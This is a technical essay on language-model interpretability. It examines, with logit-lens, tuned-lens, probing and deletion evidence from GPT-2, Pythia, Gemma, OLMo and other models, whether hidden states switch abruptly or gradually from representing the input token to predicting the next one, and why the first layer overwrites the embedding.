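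The tuned lens's bias towards the output also affects how it shows intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. They found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer, and they preferred even the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that the lens's learned correction can hide intermediate computation by producing something that resembles the final output.

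The tuned lens is still good evidence that predictive content exists early. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the hidden state at layer 18. The directions whose removal most affected the tuned lens's predictions also tended to be those that most affected the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89), and they found none that affected the lens but not the model. Testing whether the input is there as well would require a probe, a similar map trained to return the input token.

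### What would count as abrupt?

A fair test has to measure from both ends, because leaving the input and reaching the output are separate events. A layer could do the first abruptly and leave the second to the rest of the stack. Lys and colleagues measured both in their study of Gemma and two other models. One of their measures places each state on a line between the input token's embedding and the next token's, with 0 at the input and 1 at the output:

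position = (h − e_in) · (e_out − e_in) / ‖e_out − e_in‖²

This measure is ambiguous on its own. If the two embeddings are equally long, a state at right angles to both scores exactly 0.5, the same as a state halfway between them. A curve that climbs steadily to 0.5 might therefore show a gradual approach to the output or only a loss of the input. Lys and colleagues also report the similarity to each embedding separately, which can distinguish these cases.

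Agreement among several measures is stronger evidence than any single curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) rules out a quirk of one metric as the explanation for sudden changes during training, because several continuous measures shifted together in all five training runs. But the measures must not all depend on the same instrument. In the compass example, top guess, rank and KL divergence all jump together because all three come from the logit lens. At least one measure should bypass the unembedding, by using a trained probe or comparing hidden states directly.

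Changes in the length of the hidden state can distort direct comparisons, as Pythia's two outlier dimensions can. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that in a 46-layer Gemma model, the average hidden state grows from a length of about 940 after the first layer to 42,900 after the last. Any measure sensitive to length would count this growth as movement, even if the direction never changed.

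A claim that a change is abrupt should also include its size. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) places a boundary where neighbouring layers are least alike compared with the pairs around them, and looks for matching changes in probe scores and attention patterns. This finds where change is fastest, but even a nearly smooth curve has a fastest point. The emotion paper is more informative because it gives the size of the largest step. Its similarity curve rises sharply over about five layers, but the least similar neighbouring layers still score 0.94 out of 1, so the paper calls the change sharp but not discontinuous.

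For example, a change could be called abrupt if a single layer makes at least half of it. That would be a demanding standard in a 48-layer model, where an even split would give each layer about 2 percent, but in a two-layer model even an even split would meet it. Any such cutoff is partly arbitrary, and Barez and colleagues note that thresholds in this field often lack a theoretical basis. Researchers can at least fix the cutoff before they look at the plot. They should also apply it to a continuous quantity, such as probability, because a plot of top guesses can make a small change look complete. A token whose probability drops from 0.34 to 0.32 can fall from first place to second.

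Finally, the test has to measure each token separately before averaging, because tokens can switch at different depths, as they did in the Gemma passage. If 26 tokens each switched completely within one layer, each at a different layer, their average would be a straight line.

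## Do other language models switch from input to output abruptly or gradually?

In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the input token stays readable for many layers, and the change to the next token comes late, with no sharp boundary. Lys and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 random sequences of Wikipedia text from the Wikitext dataset and decoded every hidden state with the logit lens. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the input token and how often they included the actual next token. The early layers decode to the input token and the late layers to the next token, with a stretch in between that decodes to nothing meaningful. The change happens around layer 17 of 26.

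This is close to what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2 in 2020. The states resemble the input in the early layers and the output in the late layers, and the unreadable stretch corresponds to the sag in the middle of the U. The changeover happens later than "gradual" might suggest, but it is very different from the one in GPT-2, where the input token almost never ranked first after layer 1.

The two curves can cross at layer 17 even if both are low by then, so the crossover doesn't show that the input turns directly into the output there. Lys and colleagues' layer-by-layer decoding of the Fourier passage suggests a long gap between input and output. The full stretch they decoded is "musical chord into the intensities of its", and the next word in the article is "constituent".

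| Token | Last layer that decodes to the token itself | First layer that decodes to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| musical | 20 | never |
| chord | 9 | 18 |
| into | 6 or earlier | never |
| the | 10 | never |
| intensities | 6 or earlier | 18–20 |
| of | 6 or earlier | 21–26 |
| its | 9 | 18 |

The seven tokens in this sentence stop decoding as themselves at depths spread over most of the model, from the first few layers to layer 20. None of them decodes to the correct next token before layer 18, near the top. For "chord", eight layers in a row decode to neither the input token nor the correct next token, and for "intensities" at least eleven do. Seven tokens are too few to establish a general rule.

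Because tokens switch at such different depths, we can't tell from the smooth Wikitext averages whether the switch is gradual at any one position. We can't tell from the table either, since it records only top guesses.

### Beyond Gemma

To avoid depending on a top-five cutoff, Lys and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each state and the embeddings of the input token and the next token. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They used this and the position measure described earlier, which places a state on the line from one embedding to the other, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. All three models move from the input side to the output side in late layers. The paper plots the curves but gives no layer number for Llama or Mistral, describing their transition depths only as different but qualitatively similar.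 These results are decent evidence that a late shift isn't peculiar to Gemma, but they don't show how late it usually happens.

The Mistral result is the hardest to interpret, because Mistral-7B doesn't tie its embeddings and Lys and colleagues don't specify whether they used the next token's input vector or its output vector. The choice matters a great deal. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input vector with its own output vector in two untied models. The average cosine similarity was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, about what unrelated vectors would give. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one set to the other, the similarity for OLMo was only 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also finds the two sets largely at right angles in several untied models.

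When the vectors differ this much, the logit lens may fail to identify the input token even at the embedding, which rules out the simplest version of the GPT-2 test for many current models. According to *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), every Gemma model has tied embeddings, as do the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B don't. The findings for Gemma and Llama-3.2-3B are therefore more secure.

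The input token also stays readable in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the two tied models whose lens readings often repeat it in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues show this with one passage for each model, using the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, but give no averages over a large body of text. OPT-125M is still a useful example because it closely resembles the smallest GPT-2. Both have 12 layers, tied embeddings and about 125 million parameters, and both learned to predict the next token. The largest GPT-2 is much deeper and bigger, but it has the same training objective and also ties its embeddings, so those two features can't be enough on their own to make the input token unreadable in the first layer.

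Tying also doesn't seem to bring a model closer to its final prediction at the input layer, even though a tied model uses the same vectors for its input and output. Lopardo and colleagues tested this by training a tuned lens on each of two releases of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. At the input layer, the lens's divergence from the final distribution was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed only gradually over later layers. They found a difference in the same direction between GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, and between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo models, for example, were trained on different versions of their training data, and the two Qwen models differ in size.

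### How the prediction arrives

Whether the output appears late or gradually depends heavily on the lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained tuned lenses for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on about 16 million tokens of fresh text. For each layer, it measured how often the lens's top guess was the model's final token. It then divided each model's depth into three phases, which on average take up 20, 59 and 21 percent of the layers:

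| Phase | Tuned lens finds the final token | Logit lens finds the final token |
|---|---|---|
| First | from 20% of positions, rising to 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Last | still rising | 30–50% |

The tuned lens's success rate rises smoothly in all eight models, while the logit lens's barely changes until the last fifth of the network. These results can both be right, because only the tuned lens corrects for differences in format between layers. This evidence suggests that the models form their predictions gradually and convert them late into a format the logit lens can read.

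The starting figure is uncertain because the paper gives about 20 percent in its summary and 28 to 33 percent in its results. More importantly, the first measurement comes after layer 1, so these curves can't show a jump between the embedding and layer 1, which is where GPT-2 had its jump. The number of phases also shouldn't carry much weight, because the method looks for one breakpoint in each half of a profile that rises, levels off and falls, and so always divides a model into three.

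Studies that use the logit lens agree that the prediction appears late. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about family relationships that ended just before the answer, such as "daughter" or "uncle". At each layer, they added up the probabilities that the lens gave to all 14 possible answers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters, the total became very high from about two thirds of the way through the network. This happened latest in the Qwen2.5 models and earliest in Phi-4. The two-thirds point is near Gemma's changeover, but this measure only tests whether the lens gives high probability to family words in general, which is easier than identifying the correct one.

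An experiment in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* supports a fairly distinct transition without using a lens. It took the hidden state at the answer position while a model was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and pasted it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When the state was pasted into an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, so the later layers had replaced whatever the state contained about the answer. When it was pasted into a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", although the question offered neither. A tuned lens placed the transition at about the same depth in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B. However, this task may produce a cleaner transition than ordinary text does because it allows so few answers.

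### A slow turn can look like a switch

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared hidden states with each other rather than with the vocabulary. They ran six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families on 1,024 stretches of web text, each 256 tokens long. For each text, they recorded the hidden state at the last position after every layer and called the final state the text's endpoint. At each layer, they then counted how many of the other 1,023 texts had endpoints closer to the current state than its own endpoint was. A count of zero means that the state's own endpoint is already the nearest of the 1,024.

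In all six models, the state after layer 1 is closer to its own endpoint than to the average of the others, yet many individual rivals are closer still. The number of rivals generally falls with depth, in places very steeply. But a steep fall in the count doesn't require a sudden change in the state. Mudarisov and colleagues show this with an idealised model in which endpoints point in all directions equally. If a is the cosine similarity between a state and its own endpoint (leaving out any direction that all endpoints share), and D is the number of dimensions, the fraction of rivals is roughly

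fraction closer ≈ 1 − Φ(a·√D)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,023 other endpoints, this gives:

| Cosine similarity to own endpoint | Expected rivals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 512 |
| 0.01 | 335 |
| 0.02 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.10 | fewer than 1 |

A turn of less than five degrees takes the state from 0.02 to 0.10 and cuts its rivals from 190 to almost none. A plot of the number of rivals would therefore show an abrupt switch even if the state turned at a steady rate. Real endpoints aren't spread evenly, so the exact numbers will differ, but the same thing could happen with any measure that ranks a state's true destination against many alternatives, including a token's rank in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more.

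The path isn't straight either. If a state moved straight to its endpoint, then once it was closer to that endpoint than to a rival, it would stay closer, so no new rivals could appear. Mudarisov and colleagues prove this for both straight-line distance and cosine distance. In the real models, new rivals keep appearing under cosine distance, even at depths where the total number of rivals is falling, and especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. So the trajectories bend or double back, which is evidence against the idea that the state moves steadily from input to output, even where the averages are smooth.

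### What the early layers build

A layer that no longer decodes to the input token might contain a richer description of the input rather than a prediction, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy afterwards. Intervening on the first layer, however, did catastrophic damage and made the models' predictions extremely uncertain.

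From these results and further measurements, some of which included Microsoft's Phi models, they suggest that inference has four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | The model builds up facts about the text that may be useful later | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the prediction |
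| Prediction ensembling | Many components jointly promote likely next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | The model removes features it no longer needs and adjusts its confidence | Neurons that lower tokens' scores outnumber those that raise them |

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. This is almost literally true of the first MLP in the Pythia models. These models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives the current token's embedding before attention has added any context, and it works like a second lookup table. In the next layers, the model starts to combine information from different tokens. For example, one attention head in the second layer of Pythia-2.8B copies information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last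 piece.

This may explain states that match neither the input nor the output. Suppose a model splits "autoregressive" into "aut", "oreg" and "ressive". At the third piece, a useful state would represent the whole word, which isn't in the vocabulary. A lens that can only return vocabulary tokens cannot show it well. The state would have moved away from "ressive" while holding more information about the input than it did at the start.

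The four stages are a hypothesis, and Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may be processed differently. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. They use the logit lens to infer that the second stage makes little progress towards a prediction, but the tuned lenses trained on Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 show steady progress at comparable depths. The models differ, but the choice of lens probably explains much of the disagreement. The claim that early layers combine neighbouring tokens is more secure, because it rests on attention patterns and deletions, which don't depend on the unembedding.

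### Are early guesses predictions or a default?

nostalgebraist interpreted GPT-2's early readings as rough guesses about the next token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* provides the first large-scale numbers on such guesses. It cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points and used tuned lenses to get a top guess at every layer of the largest GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It then sorted the guesses by how common each token is. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they account for more than 75 percent of the top guesses after layer 1, but only about 33 percent of the model's final choices. The other three models show a similar trend.

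By the final layer, Pythia has changed about 80 percent of the layer-1 guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and almost all of those outside the thousand most common. The paper concludes that models start with statistical guesses because they have little context, and refine them as more context becomes available.

Alternatively, "the" could be a default supplied by the tuned lens, and the early layers might not be predicting the next token at all. The lens has to return some distribution even if the hidden state contains nothing useful about the next token. The best it can do then is return the average of the model's predictions, which ranks common words highest.

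The paper offers three arguments against this, and two of them are weak. The first is that common words dominate only the early layers, whereas a bias in the lens should appear at every layer because the training procedure is the same throughout. But a lens would fall back on common words where the hidden state carried little information, so the default explanation predicts the same pattern. The second is that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. But a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average would match those probabilities exactly.

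The third argument is better. The paper retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" remained the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. This suggests that the preference for "the" comes at least partly from the hidden states. But it doesn't show that the preference depends on the text, because every state could favor "the" by the same amount.

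A more direct test is to compare the early guesses with a lens that always returns "the". "The" makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text. If its share of the ten most common tokens is the same among the model's final choices as in the text, it would be the final choice about 6 or 7 percent of the time, and the fixed lens would agree with the final layer at that rate. When Pythia's layer-1 guess is one of the ten most common tokens, it agrees with the final layer about 20 percent of the time. The tuned lenses for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 agree with it at 20 to 33 percent of positions after layer 1. The studies use different texts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that the early guesses must be responding to something in the input.

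The paper's results for determiners, such as "the" or "a", are weaker evidence than they seem for its claim that easy words need fewer layers. When the model's final choice is a determiner, that token first reaches the top of the lens around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20. But if the lens returns "the" nearly everywhere in the early layers, it will appear to have found the answer early whenever the answer is "the". The results for multi-part facts don't have this problem, because the answers are names. When a fact takes three tokens, the first reaches a top rank around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This suggests that by layer 12 the model can use what it has just written to predict an uncommon word.

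### How much comes from the current token?

A model can do better than a fixed guess without using much context. For example, it could learn from pairs of neighbouring words alone that "the" is a good guess after "of". Separating the effect of the current token from that of the wider context requires comparing texts that end in the same token.

Mudarisov and colleagues did this in a second experiment. They chose 50 common tokens and collected 40 texts ending in each, for a total of 2,000 per model. For every text, they counted rivals among the 39 others with the same last token, and then among 39 with a different last token. If the state after layer 1 contained only the current token, texts with the same last token would all have the same state at that point, and on average about half of the 39 would be closer to it than its own endpoint. These are the results after layer 1, using cosine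 distance:

| Model | Rivals with the same last token | Rivals with a different last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.4% (about 14 of 39) | 5.8% (about 2 of 39) |
| Gemma-7B | 25.3% (about 10 of 39) | 5.9% (about 2 of 39) |

Much of the information in the state clearly comes from the current token, since the number of rivals rises several times when they share that token. But both same-token figures are below one half, so the state already contains something about the wider context. In all six models, a state after layer 1 was closer to its own endpoint than to the average endpoint of texts with the same last token.

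They also tried subtracting the part of each state that points along the current token's embedding. With cosine distance, the preference for the right endpoint remained at layer 1 in all six models, though by only 0.016 in Gemma-2B. With straight-line distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, the preference didn't appear until layer 5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The subtraction removes only one direction, so if the first layer has already copied the token's identity into other directions, as a second lookup table would, most of that information is still there.

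Early closeness to the endpoint also need not mean early prediction, because each layer adds to the running total. Unless later layers cancel it, the state after layer 1 is part of the endpoint, so it could lie closer to its own endpoint than to others even if it contained no information about the next token. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge that information carried through in this way may contribute to their result. A more decisive experiment would keep the current token fixed, vary the text before it, and check whether the tuned lens's early guesses change in the same direction as the model's final predictions. If they did, the early layers would be predicting from context. If the guesses stayed the same, they would reflect only the current token or a general preference for common words.

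## Why would the first layer overwrite the input token?

*interpreting GPT* argued for gradual change because a layer can easily leave its vector unchanged and weight decay favours many small changes over one large one. If so, the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 should each change the vector by roughly the same amount.

This argument may well be right about the amount of work each layer does but wrong about the input token, because equal amounts of work can still produce an abrupt change at the first layer.

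### Equal steps, unequal effects

Suppose the first layer adds an update at right angles to the embedding and r times as long. The cosine similarity between the new state and the embedding is then

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

After an update 0.3 times as long as the embedding, the cosine between the state and the embedding is 0.96, so the state still looks almost exactly like the input. After an update three times the embedding's length, the cosine is 0.32. In both cases, the full embedding is still one term of the sum.

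Now let every later layer add an update of the same length, each at right angles to everything before it. After k layers, the cosine is 1/√(1 + k·r²):

| Layers completed | Updates 0.3 times the embedding's length | Updates 3 times its length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

In the right-hand column, the first layer lowers the cosine by 0.68, while the other 47 together lower it by only 0.27. All 48 layers do the same thing, except that the first adds to a short vector.

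A model can easily end up with short embeddings. Each GPT-2 layer normalises its input first, so if all the embeddings and position vectors shrank to a tenth of their length, the first layer would still add nearly the same vector, which would now be about ten times as long relative to the embedding. In a tied model the output scores would shrink too, but the learned scale in the final normalisation can make up for that. Embeddings sometimes shrink in practice. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* discusses shrinking embeddings as a possible cause of instability in one 7-billion-parameter training run.

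Relative length probably can't explain the whole GPT-2 result, because the input token also lost first place in the logit lens. In 1,600 dimensions, a randomly oriented embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.025, positive or negative, with any given state. The best of 50,000 such embeddings would reach only about 0.11. An input token with a cosine of 0.32 would easily beat them all, and with equal steps it would stay in first place for about ten layers. This is only a rough guide, since real embeddings aren't randomly oriented or equally long, but it suggests that GPT-2's first layer adds something that raises other tokens' scores or lowers the input token's, unless the layer's update is more than nine times as long as the embedding.

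### A token that predicts itself

Tied embeddings are a good reason for a model's layers to work against the input token, because they would cause two errors that some layer has to correct. If no layer changed the vector, the score of token b after token a would be the dot product of their embeddings. When all embeddings are equally long, a token's highest score is with itself, so the model would predict "Barack" after "Barack". The dot product is also the same in both directions, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although the first order is far more common.

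*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes part of a mechanism for this overwriting in Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream. Some neurons respond to only one to five tokens, usually variants of the same word. One such neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model responds to "weather" and "Weather". It lowers the scores of those two tokens and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Another responds to "school", lowers its score, and raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district".

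Over 80 percent of these token detectors write updates that point away from the tokens that activate them. Only about half would do so if their directions were random, so this is unlikely to be chance. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token, whereas earlier accounts assumed that other updates simply obscured it. But an update's direction doesn't show how much of the fading it causes. To measure that, one could switch the detectors off and see whether the input token stays readable for longer.

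These neurons also occur throughout the first half of the network, not just in the first layer, and each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't. In the largest OPT model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000. If each token faded at the layer containing its detector, different tokens would fade at different depths, and the fading would look gradual when averaged over many tokens.

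GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, has a suppression mechanism even further from the first layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied an attention head in the eleventh layer that lowers a word's score when the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", naive copying would predict "love" again, so the head lowers the score of "love".

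McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative theories of why such heads form, one of which is that tied embeddings make each token predict itself. The strongest heads they found support this theory, since they were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT models, which all have tied embeddings. But weaker ones also appear in the Pythia models, which don't. The theory also predicts that function words such as "of" and "the" should need less suppression, because their vectors are shorter and the words therefore predict themselves less strongly. The head often doesn't suppress function words, but McDougall and colleagues point out that their other two theories would also predict this.

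Tying explains why a model must remove the input token at some point, but not why it would do so in the first layer. Researchers have found this suppression spread over half the network in one model family and near the top in another.

### The first MLP as a second embedding

The first layer might overwrite the embedding because it replaces it with a better one. Three studies of GPT-2 small point this way.

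*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and compared its scores for the right name, "Mary", and the wrong one, "John". Knocking out the first MLP made the model prefer "John". Knocking out any other single MLP made little difference, and knocking out all eleven others together did about as much damage as knocking out the first alone.

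*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) ran similar tests on sequences of numbers and months. The two most important MLPs were in the first and tenth layers. The paper suggests that the first acts as a "further embedding", and the tenth seems to do the counting. With "1 2 3" as the text, the lens's top guess is "3" at some point between the seventh and ninth layers, and "4" from the tenth layer on. Even in a GPT-2 model, then, the input token can be the top guess well above the first layer, although the lens would also show "3" if the model were predicting that the number will repeat.

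Both studies show that the first MLP matters, but not that it acts as an embedding. McDougall and colleagues tested that idea more directly. They ran GPT-2 small on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 web documents, subtracting each token's original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. If later layers relied on that embedding, the predictions should have become much worse. But the average loss barely changed, falling from 3.047 to 3.044, so this model can do without the original embedding from the second layer on.

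The model still needs the token's identity, so the later layers must get it from what the first layer wrote. McDougall and colleagues therefore define an "effective embedding", which is the output of the first MLP when the first layer's attention is switched off. With attention off, this vector depends only on the current token, as an ordinary embedding does.

The deletion test also gives evidence about how the first layer overwrites its input. If the layer had cancelled a long embedding by adding its exact negative, subtracting the embedding again would leave that negative behind, and every later layer would receive an input unlike those in training. The loss barely moved, so either the embedding is short compared with what the first layer adds, or later layers mostly ignore its direction. Both possibilities fit a large update that drowns out the embedding better than they fit careful cancellation.

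Researchers now use the second embedding as a tool. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) works out what attention heads do from a model's weights, without running any text through the model. For nearly every model it studied, including GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, it began by passing the token embeddings through the first MLP. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where skipping the MLP gave better results, so the second embedding is common but not universal.

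The overwrite is a little puzzling in Pythia, whose input and output embeddings are untied. A tied matrix has to serve as both, so it makes sense for a tied model to build a separate input vector in its first layer. But an untied model could store that better vector in its embedding matrix and use the first MLP for something else. One possible reason it doesn't is that input embeddings change slowly during training. Lopardo and colleagues followed an untied version of OLMo-1B through its first 20,000 training steps. By the end, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. If the input vectors stay close to their random starting values for that long, the first MLP has time to learn to produce the better vectors instead.

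### Does the jump come from context?

One reader of *interpreting GPT* had a simpler explanation. They said we should expect the prediction to improve a lot at the first layer, because that is the first layer to bring in context.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, provide good evidence that much of the jump doesn't need context. They measured the jump without the logit lens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the hidden states back to the input embeddings and another from the hidden states to the model's final states, using 128,000 tokens of web text. A linear map can stretch and rotate vectors. They ignored the stretching and recorded the median angle of rotation, so that an angle of zero means the states already point the right way. These are the results for the full GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters:

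| Hidden state | Rotation back to the input | Rotation to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0° | 70.5° |
| After layer 1 | 56.2° | 46.3° |

The first of 36 layers makes about a third of the turn towards the output. That is abrupt compared with an even split, which would give each layer about 2 degrees, but the later layers still make most of the turn. The full Pythia models also turn sharply at the first layer. Their embeddings are untied, so the jump doesn't require tied embeddings.

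Chang and Bergen also looked for the smallest part of each model that could make bigram predictions, that is, predict the next token from the current token alone (for example, "Obama" after "Barack"). They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that set most of them to zero. In GPT-2 large, about 728,000 weights were enough, or 0.1 percent of those outside the embeddings. On real text, this subnetwork's surprisal (negative log probability) for each token correlated at 0.946 with the surprisal calculated from the true bigram frequencies. In the models whose structure they examined in detail, the first MLP held the largest share of the remaining weights.

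The subnetworks largely reproduce the turn at the first layer. In Pythia-160M, the subnetwork's first layer rotates the states 47 degrees away from the input and reduces the remaining rotation to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random sets of weights with the same size and layout produce a much smaller effect. The subnetworks were trained to use only the current token, so their turn is hard to reconcile with the idea that context causes the jump. In addition, the first MLP in Pythia has no access to context.

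Finding a subnetwork doesn't prove that training created it, however. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, so a large enough random model evidently contains one. In a completely random Pythia-1B, the correlation was 0.896. Inserting the trained embedding and unembedding matrices raised it to 0.986, practically the same as in the fully trained model.

The deletion experiments are more convincing. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model ruins its predictions and makes it repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same places has almost no effect. So the trained model depends on these weights, though it may also use them for other things.

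Context still contributes something in the first layer, and Mudarisov and colleagues found traces of it in every model they tested. But the first layer can do most of the visible overwriting using only the current token.

### Could the input survive as a guess?

If the first MLP turns "Barack" into something like "Obama", information about the input token might be preserved as a representation of the tokens that usually follow it. nostalgebraist considered this idea but doubted it, partly because every later layer would have to memorise how to translate those likely next tokens back into the input token.

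The second embedding weakens this objection. Later layers learn to work with whatever vector the first layer produces, so they don't need to translate it back. An attention head that detects "plasma" can respond directly to the vector that the first MLP produces for "plasma".

A more basic difficulty is that many tokens have almost the same successors. Much the same words follow "Monday" and "Tuesday", yet a model must tell the two apart if it has to repeat "Tuesday" later in a text. Either the state preserves very small differences between the two sets of successors, or it contains more than a guess about the next token. The second option seems much more likely, since a vector of 1,600 numbers can hold both a guess and a label for the token that produced it.

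It is also hard to establish that the first layer makes a guess at all. Chang and Bergen explicitly don't claim that trained models make bigram predictions in their early layers, even though their results would fit that view. They consider the plain logit lens too unreliable there and the tuned lens too powerful. To show how much a tuned lens could add, they fitted a linear map from raw embeddings, before any layer has run, to bigram predictions. It reached a correlation of 0.936 in Pythia-1B and 0.921 in a retrained GPT-2 small, though only 0.615 in Pythia-160M. If a tuned lens produces "Obama" after the first layer, it might therefore have produced it just as easily from the embedding.

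### How tying shapes the embedding

A tied matrix might give the first layer more to overwrite. Lopardo and colleagues compared the embedding matrix of the tied OLMo-1B with the two matrices of the untied release. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so they first fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices and then measured the average cosine similarity for each token:

| Tied matrix compared with | OLMo-1B | GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B |
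|---|---|---|
| Untied output matrix | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input matrix | 0.525 | 0.507 |

The tied matrix looks more like an output matrix in both cases. Nearest neighbours in Qwen3 show the same pattern. Of a token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied matrix, 71 percent are also its neighbours in the untied model's output matrix, compared with 37 percent in the untied model's input matrix. This is decent evidence because the pattern appears in three families, but the tied and untied models in each pair also differ in other ways, and each setting has only one training run.

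Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to training. A tied matrix gets one learning signal from its use at the input and another from its use at the output, and in the first 1,000 steps the output side supplied about 70 percent of the total. To test whether this imbalance causes the bias, they retrained OLMo-1B with the input signal multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369.

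Both numbers moved in the predicted direction, but the gap between them shrank by only about an eighth. If the output side normally supplies 70 percent of the signal and the input side 30, multiplying the input side by five should raise its share to about two thirds. Yet the matrix still resembled an output matrix much more than an input matrix. So the imbalance may contribute to the bias, but something else must account for most of it.

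Lopardo and colleagues also argue that tying handicaps the first layers, because the tuned lens diverges more from the final prediction at the input of the tied OLMo-1B than at the input of the untied one. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A translator normally starts as the identity matrix, so before training it predicts the input token with near certainty in a tied model and something closer to noise in an untied one. Training therefore has to change the tied model's translator much more, and after the same number of steps that translator may be further from convergence.

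The results for the other families make this more plausible. At the input of the tied Qwen3-4B, the divergence is about 25 bits. A lens that gave each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 17.2 bits. GPT-Neo's divergence of 17 bits is also above the ceiling for such a lens, which is 15.6 bits for its vocabulary. Training can't have fitted these lenses well, so their high divergences are weak evidence about the models.

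### Weakening the old vector

If the embedding gets in the way after the first layer, a model might do better with less of it. Lys and colleagues tried this on 12-layer models in the style of GPT-2, with 150 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text. They multiplied the old vector by a number α before adding the layer's output:

h(k) = α · h(k−1) + f(h(k−1))

Setting α to 1 gives an ordinary transformer, and setting it to 0 leaves only the layer's own output. Removing the old vector completely made training worse, so they only weakened it. They trained one model for each of the 12 positions where the vector could be weakened, and weakening it at the first layer consistently lowered the validation loss.

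This fits the deletion test on GPT-2 small. In both cases, the original embedding is unnecessary once the first layer has run, and perhaps slightly harmful.

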